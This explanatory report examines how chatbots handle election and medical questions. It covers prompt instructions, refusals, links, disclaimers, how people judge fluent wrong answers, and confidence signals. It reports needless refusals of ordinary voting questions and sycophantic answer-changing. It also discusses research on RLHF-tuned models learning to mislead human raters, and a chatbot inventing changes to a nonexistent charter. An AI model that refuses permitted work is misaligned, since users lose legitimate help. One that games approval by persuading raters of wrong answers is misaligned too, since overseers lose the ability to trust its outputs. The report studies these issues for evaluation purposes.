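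Incorrect content fell from 10.3% of conversations to 2.1%, and asking too many questions at once fell from 27.7% to 1.1%. Skipped steps fell only from 43.9% to 32.2%. The share of conversations in which chatbots gave answers away early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%, though with 100 students in each group this rise could be due to chance.

This is some of the best evidence that added instructions can reduce factual errors in conversations with real people, but it doesn't show which instruction reduced them. The modified chatbots also gave students less information at a time, and may have made fewer mistakes partly because they made fewer claims. The students were playing a role for three minutes or more instead of doing their own coursework, and nobody measured whether they learned anything.

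### The instructions compared

The figures in this table come from different tests, so their sizes aren't comparable from one row to the next.

| Instruction or training | Model | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution that the information may be inaccurate | GPT-4o | Hallucinations about invented details fell from 53% to 23% | Not measured on genuine details |
| Freedom to abstain, compared with an order to guess | GPT-5-mini | Up to 57 fewer wrong answers per 100 | About 6 fewer right answers per 100 |
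| Direct command against sycophancy | An OpenAI model | Changed answers after "Are you sure?" fell from 36% to 30% | Changed answers rose from 27% to 33% when the user suggested one |
| Added prompts for teachers' chatbots | Ten chatbots | Conversations with incorrect content fell from 10.3% to 2.1% | Early answers rose from 6.0% to 9.8%, possibly by chance |
| Training in a warm style | Five models | Friendlier replies | Errors rose by 7.4 points on average |
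| Request for short answers | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Shorter replies | Resistance to hallucination fell from 84% to 64% |
| Instruction to persuade with many facts | GPT-4o (March 2025) | More persuasive replies | 62% of claims accurate, compared with 78% |

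## Do refusals, redirects and disclaimers reduce harm?

A company can make its chatbot less harmful without making its answers more accurate. The chatbot can decline a risky question, send the person to an official source, or add a warning to its answer. Each of these measures probably prevents some harm, but researchers have mostly counted how often chatbots use them and have rarely checked what happens to users afterwards. Refusals also deprive many people of answers that would have been correct.

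### How to calculate the harm

For any question, the expected harm from wrong answers is

chance of answering × chance the answer is wrong × chance the user acts on it × cost of acting on it

Refusals reduce the number of questions a chatbot answers, and making it more accurate reduces the share of those answers that are wrong. Warnings and links to official sites are supposed to reduce how often people act on the wrong answers.

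Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for their voter registration deadline, and it gives 10% of them the wrong date. If half of those people rely on that date, and a fifth of that half miss the real deadline, 10 people lose the chance to vote (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2). A link to the official site might persuade a few more people to check, reducing the share who rely on the wrong date from 50% to 40%. Two fewer people would then lose the chance to vote, even though the chatbot is wrong just as often.

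If the chatbot refuses to give any dates, nobody gets a wrong one. But if 2% of the 1,000 people it refuses don't look elsewhere and miss the deadline, 20 people lose their vote, including about 18 who would have received the right date. Adding a link to the refusal might cut that 2% to 0.5%.

| Policy | Wrong answers | Votes lost to wrong answers | Votes lost by people who give up | Total votes lost |
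|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Answer and link to the official site | 100 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Refuse and link to the official site | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real problem with audits. An auditor who counted only wrong answers would give both kinds of refusal a perfect score, even though the plain refusal leads to the most lost votes.

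The best policy can also change as a chatbot improves. If the error rate were 2% instead of 10%, answering everyone would lose only two votes, while refusing with a link would still lose five. Refusals are easier to justify for questions such as drug doses, where a single mistake can do serious harm.

### Refusing to recommend candidates

The day before the midterms, McQue reported on NPR's test of whether chatbots would tell people whom to vote for. The test covered Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, and used three fictional New York voters: a liberal, a conservative and an independent. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, all five declined at first. As the conversations went on, all but Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative lists of candidates to consider, but none gave a list to the independent.

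OpenAI objected that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that Claude had framed its two lists as responses to the criteria in the prompts, and that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions for such requests. It added that people asked for voting advice in only about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in a late-September sample. Meta pointed to the more than $30 billion it had spent on safety and security over a decade. SpaceX, which owns Grok, didn't respond.

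Such requests appear to be rare, based on Anthropic's figure, although they probably became more common once people had their ballots. Ordinary voters make them as well as testers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles County voter facing dozens of local contests, photographed the ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for, but Claude initially declined to say.

Refusals may be less reliable in long conversations than in short ones. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 100% and 99.8% of 600 election prompts appropriately. In longer simulated conversations about influence operations, the rates fell to 94% and 90%. The requests also differed, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop.

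NPR's test is good evidence that the chatbots didn't follow their own rule. It is weaker evidence of harm, because an accurate list of candidates who match someone's stated views could be useful. A rule that chatbots drop when people persist is still hard to defend, since it withholds advice only from those who accept the first refusal.

### Links in place of answers

Google replaced its written election summaries with links on or around February 2, 2026, during States United's second round of tests. Before the change, the summaries averaged about 225 words and 3.7 links. Afterwards, the responses averaged 9.6 links with no explanatory text. Written summaries came back on some days in February. In spot checks, Google still wrote summaries for other subjects.

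Before the switch, 55.6% of Google's summaries mentioned the state's official election site, and afterwards none did. States United considers this a serious loss for voters. The drop is partly due to how the researchers defined a mention, since they counted only text that recommended the site. The new responses still had an average of 1.6 to 1.9 links to state government pages, so a voter could reach an official page but had to work out which link to choose.

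The linked pages can also be wrong. In the second round, 12.3% of all links from ChatGPT and Google went to Wikipedia. Another 7.6% went either to sites such as Reddit and YouTube, which mix official and unreliable material, or to sites known for misleading election content. In NPR's separate test on foreign propaganda, search results failed about twice as often as chatbots' answers.

The switch also had few if any false claims to prevent on the questions States United asked, since the researchers found none in the written summaries from that round either. The summaries may have contained mistakes on harder questions.

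When the researchers asked Google's AI to explain the change, its answer included reducing hallucinations and making AI search more monetizable. States United is wrong to treat this answer as the company's stated rationale, because a chatbot can make up a plausible motive for its owner as easily as it can make up anything else.

### How often chatbots point to official sites

ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 39.4% of its answers in the second round. The rate was 88% for questions about where to find the nearest polling place and 34% for all other questions. Without the user's address, a chatbot can't name the nearest polling place, so it has to send the user elsewhere. Links to state election sites were almost entirely missing from answers about who was running, even though those answers were the most likely to be incomplete.

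De la Fuente and colleagues used a broader measure and found higher rates. When a question contained a false or misleading claim, the models directed people to reliable sources of any kind in 81% of English answers and 69% of Spanish ones. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 did so more than 90% of the time, compared with about 40% for Muse Spark.

Citing official sources doesn't guarantee a better answer. On ordinary voting questions, government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, yet these were the two most accurate models. A link to an official source may still help someone who opens it, but neither team measured how many people would.

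Companies have also used redirects to respond quickly to complaints. In August 2024, five state election officials complained that Grok was giving false ballot deadlines. Fortune (2024) reports that Grok's election answers then began to appear below a line directing users to Vote.gov.

### Partnerships with election-information providers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all work with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting rules and deadlines. On Claude.ai, a banner next to the answer directs people to TurboVote, the nonprofit's voter service. OpenAI announced on October 20, 2026, that the nonprofit's information was available in ChatGPT, with links to official sources. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) describes similar tools for Google's AI Mode, AI Overviews and Gemini app.

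A banner can only make people less likely to act on a mistake. States United points out that it works even when the answer is wrong. Information supplied to the chatbot can prevent mistakes, but only on the subjects it covers and only if the model uses it.

Schaul and Duncan found that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships "did not prevent significant errors" in the Washington Post's voter guides. This is strong evidence that the partnerships aren't enough, but not that they are useless. The Post asked for every race and candidate at an address, while the partnerships mainly provide voting rules, dates and locations. A fair test would compare the same chatbot with and without the partner's information.

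Some of the errors came from websites that AI had helped to write. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district after citing a small site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner was surprised that ChatGPT had used it and told the Post, "I'm just a guy with a laptop." A partnership would prevent this kind of error only if the chatbot used the partner's information instead of other sites its search found.

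Companies can also treat evidence that a safeguard is working as evidence that the answers are correct. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 95% of questions about the midterms, and concluded that the model consistently gave users up-to-date information. Two months later, de la Fuente and colleagues tested the same model with web search on. They found that more than a third of its English answers to ordinary voting questions were wrong, outdated or incomplete, and that it referred to 2024 dates nine times.

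### The decline of medical disclaimers

Newer chatbots warn people much less often that they aren't doctors. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from five companies 500 common medical questions, three times each, in early 2025. Explicit statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" appeared in 26.3% of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model. The average fell to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

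The rate also varied with the subject. Across all the models, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about medication, two subjects where a doctor might want them more often.

The paper reports a similar fall in disclaimers for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match the paper's other results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 69% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of mammograms and skin images, which would bring the average for the four 2025 models to about 10%. The decline was therefore probably smaller than the paper states.

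Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so an answer that told someone with chest pain to call an ambulance would count as having none, although that advice is far more useful than "I am an AI". They also used APIs, so they may have missed warnings shown in the apps. In 2026, Pu and colleagues found that the ChatGPT app still uses some cautious wording, though they counted a wider range of statements.

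Fewer disclaimers don't necessarily mean more harm. Across the image tests, more accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers (correlation −0.64). Suppose a newer model cuts its error rate from 20% to 10%, but without a warning, the share of people given a wrong answer who act on it rises from 40% to 60%. The share of all users who act on a wrong answer would still fall from 8% to 6%. Sharma and colleagues didn't measure either share for the medical questions, so their results show that the wording changed, but not that patients were worse off.

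A warning's position may matter too. In the Post's test, the chatbots usually warned that their voter guides could be wrong, but they often put the warning at the bottom of a long, partly incorrect answer.

### What usage policies say about legal and medical advice

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using its services to give "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a suitably qualified professional is involved. Baker Donelson, an American law firm, explained that people could still ask for legal, medical and financial advice as before. It saw the revision as essentially an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes Google and Anthropic as protecting themselves in similar ways.

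Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has extra requirements for uses that could seriously harm individuals. Such uses include legal, medical, financial, insurance and housing recommendations, according to the archive ConductAtlas. A business that uses Claude for these purposes must have a qualified person review the output and disclose that it uses AI. Anthropic has clarified that these requirements apply to output that consumers see, not to dealings between businesses.

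Human review could reduce harm, because a reviewer can catch a wrong answer before a customer reads it. How much it helps depends on how many businesses comply and how carefully their reviewers check. A clause that makes users responsible for checking helps them much less, because it changes who is liable for a mistake without making mistakes less likely. It may not always protect the company either, just as a link to the correct policy didn't protect Air Canada.

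### Needless refusals, and who loses from them

Chatbots now seem to refuse few ordinary questions about voting. De la Fuente and colleagues graded refusals separately, and the other grades account for practically all the English answers to ordinary questions. In Anthropic's test, half of the 600 prompts were legitimate requests, such as help with campaign content. Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.8%, which means about one inappropriate response, so it refused at most about one of the 300 legitimate requests. Anthropic wrote the test itself, and the test covers only elections, so needless refusals may be more common on other subjects.

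Refusals used to be more common. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted in 2024 that some chatbots wouldn't say who had won the 2020 presidential election. In Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, a test of six chatbots on German elections, Gemini and Copilot declined to answer questions about the electoral process. Refusing prevents mistakes about voting rules, but it also withholds facts that official sites publish.

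Chatbots can also withhold information without formally refusing. Nearly half of the Post's voter guides didn't name a congressional district. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions in English, 22% of Muse Spark's answers and 18% of Gemini's neither refuted nor supported the claim. Someone who asks whether a rumor is true learns little from such an answer, although a vague answer may be fair when the evidence is unclear.

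How much a refusal harms someone depends on what they do next. In AISI's experiment, people learned about as much about politics from a search engine as from a chatbot, so someone who can search instead may lose only a few minutes. Refusals do the most harm to people with no good alternative, such as someone who needs to find out a deadline that evening or can't afford a lawyer. Voters with long local ballots may also struggle to find information elsewhere. An article in Tech Policy Press argues for keeping chatbots' voting advice available while reducing risks such as made-up facts and advertisers' influence.

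### Which policies have evidence of less harm

The best evidence that a policy helps users comes from chatbots that answer from a limited set of trusted documents instead of refusing. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave California voters either a chatbot built on the official voter guide or an ordinary digital guide, and found some benefits from the chatbot. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used an AI guide based on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia, chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences than people who used their usual sources did. They also rated the guide as accurate, although users can't always judge accuracy.

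Both experiments measured benefits rather than harm, but they make a blanket refusal harder to justify when a company could supply good sources instead. The case for links-only pages is weaker because nobody has shown that voters who see them make fewer mistakes, though removing false summaries should help on subjects where the summaries are often wrong. For medical disclaimers and liability clauses, the evidence shows only that wording changed.

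The value of banners is unknown, but it would be fairly easy to measure. Anthropic could show its banner to a random half of the people who ask about registration, then compare how many in each half use TurboVote. Finding out whether the banner prevents lost votes would take a follow-up survey, because some people who use TurboVote after seeing the banner would have checked an official site anyway.

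## Can people tell when a fluent answer is wrong?

People notice some errors but miss many. In a study of health workers in India, participants said they would follow 85% of a chatbot's right answers to routine questions and 59% of its wrong ones. How many errors people notice depends on how the answer is written, who seems to be giving it and what they know about the subject. Missed errors can also affect future answers, because developers train chatbots on people's preferences.

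### Measuring reliance

To measure reliance, researchers show people a mix of right and wrong answers and record which ones they accept. The share of right answers accepted shows how much use people get out of the chatbot, and the share of wrong answers accepted is the usual measure of overreliance. Subtracting the second from the first shows how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. The difference is 100 points for someone who judges every answer correctly and zero for someone who accepts everything or rejects everything. Since people who reject everything also have zero overreliance, a low overreliance figure shows good judgment only if people still accept the right answers.

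Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, used all three measures. In August 2024 they visited 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, none of whom had used a chatbot built on a large language model. Each worker looked at four mock-ups of a question and a chatbot's reply, and said whether she would follow the advice. Two questions, such as when to give a baby the BCG vaccine, were routine and had a clear official answer. The other two concerned advice that is hard to carry out, such as what to do when a mother wants to give birth in a hospital but her family objects. About half the replies were wrong.

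On the routine questions, averaged over four versions of the chatbot, the workers followed 84.7% of right answers and 58.7% of wrong ones, a difference of 26 points. These percentages correspond to 50 of 59 right answers and 37 of 63 wrong ones. On the harder questions, the workers followed 85.5% of right answers and 61.7% of wrong ones, a difference of 24 points. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that ambiguity made the workers worse at spotting errors, but a change of two points could easily be chance with only 122 judgments on each set of questions.

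### How many wrong answers people would follow

The harm also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. This table applies the two rates for routine questions to 100 answers from each of two chatbots, one that is right 90 times and one that is right 60 times.

| | Right 90 times in 100 | Right 60 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 76.2 | 50.8 |
| Right answers rejected | 13.8 | 9.2 |
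| Wrong answers followed | 5.9 | 23.5 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 4.1 | 16.5 |
| Share of followed answers that are wrong | 7% | 32% |

People would follow about six wrong answers from the better chatbot and 23 or 24 from the worse one. Their own judgment helps much less than using the better chatbot does. It reduces the share of wrong answers among those they follow from 10% to 7% with the better chatbot and from 40% to 32% with the worse one.

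Rejecting an answer helps only if the person then finds a better one. With the better chatbot, people would reject about 18 answers, 14 of them right. To do better than someone who accepts every answer, they would need to get at least 77% of those questions right some other way. With the worse chatbot, 36% would be enough. Wadhwa and colleagues argue that rejecting good advice does little harm to a health worker, who still has her training and her supervisor. Someone at home with no doctor to call may have nothing as good to fall back on.

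The calculation assumes that people accept the same share of wrong answers no matter how common wrong answers are. Half the answers in the study were wrong, but people who use a chatbot that is nearly always right may stop looking for mistakes, so 5.9 could be too low.

### A friendly colleague and a health department

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote four versions of each reply, keeping the medical content the same. The first was neutral and only stated the advice. The second described what most health workers in the area do. The third told a story about a colleague, who was sometimes named ("Radhika, an ASHA in your area"; ASHA is the workers' job title). The fourth cited health department guidelines. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

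| Voice | Right answers followed, routine questions | Wrong answers followed, routine questions | Wrong answers followed, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 82% (9 of 11) | 56% (10 of 18) | 53% (8 of 15) |
| Most colleagues | 87% (13 of 15) | 57% (8 of 14) | 80% (12 of 15) |
| One friendly colleague | 75% (9 of 12) | 90% (18 of 20) | 100% (16 of 16) |
| Health department | 90% (19 of 21) | 9% (1 of 11) | 7% (1 of 14) |

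On routine questions, workers followed 90% of the friendly colleague's wrong advice and 9.1% of the health department's. Because the groups were small, the true rates could plausibly range from 68% to 99% for the colleague and from near zero to 41% for the department. These ranges don't overlap, so the voice almost certainly mattered, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

The workers most often followed wrong advice from the voices they liked most. In side-by-side comparisons, the friendly colleague voice won 53 of 61 and the health department voice won 11. A company that chose its chatbot's personality by user preference would have chosen the one whose mistakes users were most likely to follow.

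The interviews suggest why. One worker said that when the friendly version confirmed something she did every day, she "didn't stop to think". Another, who already knew the right answer, noticed the mistake because the official style made her slow down and compare. On harder questions, some workers took the chatbot's story about an invented colleague as evidence that the advice was practical. This is understandable, because real colleagues often know what local families will accept.

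Concluding that chatbots should sound official would be risky. These workers had been through government training, so they could compare a supposed guideline with the real one. A patient who has never read the guidelines might be more likely to trust a false guideline that carries the department's name. The workers also judged single screens in an interview, with no patient present.

### What makes a wrong answer convincing

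A reader sees an answer's wording but not the probability the model assigned to it. If that probability is 60% and the reader is 85% sure, the reader is 25 points too confident. Longer answers can widen that gap. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) cite a 2025 finding by Steyvers and colleagues that people trusted longer answers more, even when those answers were less accurate.

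Oliveira and colleagues saw something similar in their own small study. Three evaluators graded answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat to 23 prompts over three rounds. The evaluators tended to reward long answers and long lists of references, even when the references were irrelevant or the links didn't work. They also mixed up the grading criteria, for example marking an answer down on correctness because it lacked depth.

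One of the trap prompts was about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education that doesn't exist. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators objected, though all were academic researchers on the team that ran the study and knew its purpose. Three people are too few to reliably estimate how often people miss such errors, and the study had no comparison group. But it does show that educated people who have been warned in advance can still miss a problem.

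People who know the subject are more likely to notice errors. *A Human-Centric Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (2026) describes a test of a chatbot that explains insurance contracts in Quebec. Most users trusted it, and some praised it for turning jargon into plain language. But more knowledgeable participants found significant errors, including an exclusion that does not exist in the province's standard car insurance form. Plain language makes an answer easier to understand, but a reader still needs to know what the form says to check it.

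People mostly look up things they don't know, which makes it hard for them to tell when an answer is wrong. In the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, participants chose among the suggested conditions little better than at random.

### Who checks the answer

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested how much it helps people to be able to check a chatbot's answers elsewhere. The study gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, which displayed an answer to each question. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could question the chatbot, click a web search button or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They earned an extra 10 pence for each question.

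Most participants either always checked or never did. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites (not chatbots or AI summaries) for all six questions, and 63 never visited any. Whether the chatbot was right made no measurable difference to whether people checked. This is a problem because checking takes time and is most useful when people save it for doubtful answers.

People who trusted chatbots more were more likely to agree with this one, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For each standard deviation of extra trust, the odds of agreeing were multiplied by 1.7 when the answer was right and by about 2 when it was wrong. With that much extra trust, someone who would otherwise agree half the time would agree with about 63% of right answers and 67% of wrong ones.

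In the experiment, where half the answers were wrong, these effects canceled out and trust made no significant difference to overall accuracy. With a chatbot that is right nine times in ten, people who trust it more would probably get more answers right overall, though they would also accept more of its mistakes. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the questions, so some people may have reported low trust because they had just noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

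Some people were too skeptical. Those who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer, so they rejected more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. One participant complained that chatbots "were mostly wrong", although half the answers had been right.

Participants who felt more familiar with a topic agreed with the chatbot more often and did worse when it was wrong. This seems to contradict the insurance study, but few of these participants were experts. Their average familiarity was only about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a vague sense of having heard something before may make a wrong answer sound right. Participants who knew more about how chatbots work did better when the answer was wrong, though they didn't check more often.

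### What a warm tone does to the reader

Yazan and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm chatbot gave the same facts but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a friendly offer to continue. The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. Someone who agreed with the neutral chatbot's wrong answers half the time would agree with the warm one's about two-thirds of the time.

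The researchers emphasize that this effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers. But the odds rose almost as much for right answers (1.9 times, compared with 2.1), and that result narrowly missed the usual threshold, so warmth probably makes people more agreeable in general. It had no significant effect on how many questions they got right. It could still worsen overreliance in a real product, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate. Users would then see more wrong answers and accept more of them.

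Few participants seemed to be aware of the effect. Only seven mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of those seven considered the tone a reason not to trust it.

### Why searching the web didn't help

People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants fixed on the chatbot's answer, which they saw first, and stopped looking once another page agreed with it. This fits five earlier experiments they cite by Aslett and colleagues (2024), in which searching online about false or misleading news articles made people 18–22% more likely to rate them as true.

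Another possible explanation is the choice of questions. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that chatbots had failed in an earlier test, but newer models could answer most of them, so they wrote five of the six themselves. They looked for questions on which web sources conflict and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked which country has the most forest per person. The right answer at the time was Suriname, but many pages name French Guiana, which has more forest per person but is a territory of France. Someone who checked the chatbot's answer, French Guiana, would easily find pages that gave the same answer.

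The experiment therefore shows that a quick search often fails when the web itself is misleading. It provides little evidence about searches for a registration deadline or a drug dose, which a person can check on one official page. The participants may also have been unusual, because most people who started the survey left when they learned that they had to install the extension.

Participants who consulted other AI tools got more questions right, and Yazan and colleagues recommend consulting other tools. The evidence for this advice is weak, because when the same person used more AI sources than usual on a question, they were no more likely to get it right. People who consult several chatbots may be better at this kind of task. Two chatbots can also make the same mistake if they rely on the same pages.

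### How raters' mistakes get into training

People say they want accurate answers, but they don't always choose them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%. Coelho and Hale then checked 50 conversations in which the same group of people had chosen between models' replies. Twelve responses contained factual claims, and nine of these had at least one error, such as an invented book title credited to a real author. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes.

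Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate, and those users may have preferred the reply for its tone or its advice. But these choices matter more than an ordinary reader's mistake, because developers use them to train the reward models that score a chatbot's answers during tuning. If raters prefer confident answers with plausible details, such answers will score highly even if the details are false.

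The two acceptance rates show when this becomes a problem. The share of a model's answers that raters approve is

approval = share right × acceptance of right answers + share wrong × acceptance of wrong answers

Suppose raters accept answers at the same rates as the Indian health workers, and the model is right 60% of the time. Raters then approve 0.6 × 84.7% + 0.4 × 58.7%, or 74.3%, of its answers. If training makes the model right 70% of the time, approval rises to 76.9%. If accuracy stays at 60% but the wrong answers become more convincing, so that raters accept 68.7% of them, approval rises to 78.3%, which is a bigger reward than the model gets for the ten-point gain in accuracy.

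The order reverses for a model that is already right 90% of the time, where ten more points of accuracy would add 2.6 points of approval and ten points of persuasiveness would add only one. Accuracy also earns more approval when raters are better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The danger is greatest on hard questions, where the model is often wrong and raters have trouble noticing. The calculation leaves out how easily training can produce either change, and learning to sound convincing may be easier than learning new facts.

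### Did tuning make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of tuning just described. They trained small models on two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. In the second, a model wrote computer programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. The team sampled 250 questions for each task and paid participants more for correct judgments.

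One version of the reading task used a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar answers, and the other used one trained on general preferences between chatbots. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that people accepted.

| Task | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
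| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Tuning raised people's approval of the models' answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved their accuracy. In the first version of the reading task, people misjudged 58.5% of the tuned model's answers, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both times, so they weren't putting in less time. The tuned models' arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One model supported a wrong answer with an invented quotation full of statistics, and the reader cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

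*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts serious doubt on the cause. It reports major bugs in the code that may explain much of the result. The training setup cut the passages so short that most questions were impossible to answer from the remaining text. A model can't learn to answer such questions correctly, so it can raise its reward only by learning to persuade. When Chandna and colleagues fixed the problems in one version of the reading task, they found no evidence for the original claim. They didn't rerun the other version or the programming task. For programming, Wen and colleagues had rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests instead of training a reward model on human ratings, although this rule agreed with people's judgments almost as well as people agreed with one another.

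The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary tuning teaches models to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update suggests that this incentive can affect a real product, though the result in that case was flattery.

The figures from before tuning are probably more reliable, because they depend less on the disputed training. Even before tuning, experienced readers with the passage in front of them and money at stake accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers. They had only three minutes to check a passage of several thousand words, but that may be longer than many people spend checking a chatbot's answer.

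## Do confidence signals, sources and warnings help users?

Signals can help people reject wrong answers, but only if the signals are accurate. In experiments, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" and links to relevant pages reduced the share of wrong answers that people accepted. High-confidence labels made both right and wrong answers seem more accurate. Links help less than they could because most people don't open them.

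### High confidence on a wrong answer

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a houseplant, calculating an acceleration or taking a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as a starting dose of 500 milligrams instead of 100. Four of the six researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

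The researchers randomly varied what appeared with the answer. Some people saw a confidence level, which was unrelated to whether the answer was right. It appeared as a text label ("high" or "low"), as a percentage (85% or 30%), in a more prominent chat bubble, or as a sentence next to source icons, such as a remark that plant experts agreed. Others saw only source icons or nothing extra.

People then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence level, ratings averaged 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. They also averaged 3.77 for high-confidence answers and 3.62 for low-confidence ones. The arbitrary confidence level therefore affected ratings as much as whether the answer was right, though both effects were small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation. The effect of the confidence level didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

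The design of the signal mattered less than its content. No two designs differed significantly on perceived accuracy. People felt best able to judge the answer when they saw sources with a confidence sentence (3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for the bubble). Text labels and plain source icons led to more initial trust than percentages, although most of the eight people the team interviewed beforehand preferred percentages because they seemed more exact.

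Medical answers got lower accuracy ratings than the others. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence signals also worked less well on medical questions, but they found no significant difference between topics in how much the confidence level changed perceived accuracy.

At the end, participants learned whether the answer had been right. Trust fell by 1.4 points on average after a wrong answer and rose by about half a point after a right one, and the type of signal no longer made a significant difference. Trust fell most when a wrong answer had come with high confidence, perhaps partly because trust had started higher. Outside an experiment, people usually aren't told whether an answer was right, so they may go on trusting a wrong answer that was given with high confidence.

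Interviewees also understood "85% confident" in different ways. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. If 85% is the chance that each answer is right, she would accept about 15 wrong answers in every hundred.

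### What a hedge changes

Those participants only rated a screenshot. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) measured what people did with the answers. In September 2023, 404 US adults answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The hedges appeared at random on right and wrong answers.

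The first-person group agreed with the AI 75% of the time, compared with 81% for the group that saw no hedges, and got 73% of questions right, compared with 64%. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant. This table, calculated from the study's accuracy figures, separates right answers from wrong ones.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
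|---|---|---|
| Group with no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |
| No AI (gave the same answer anyway) | 77.9% | 35.3% |

A first-person hedge lowered acceptance of right answers by 3 points and of wrong answers by 8.4 points. The impersonal hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers by more, but it also lowered acceptance of right answers by almost 12 points. The first-person group was also more careful with wrong answers that had no hedge, perhaps because hedges on other answers had made them more alert. This breakdown was exploratory, and each group had only about 100 people, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

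Whether a hedge helps depends on how often the hedged answers are wrong. If a fraction w of them are wrong, first-person hedges on 100 answers stop people from accepting about 8.4 × w wrong answers and lead them to reject about 3 × (1 − w) right ones. The hedges therefore prevent more mistakes than they cause only when w is above 26%. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold falls to about 11%.

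People without AI got 74% of the questions right, more than any other group, because the AI was wrong half the time. Based on the figures in the table, even an AI that never hedged would have improved people's results if it had been wrong less than about a quarter of the time.

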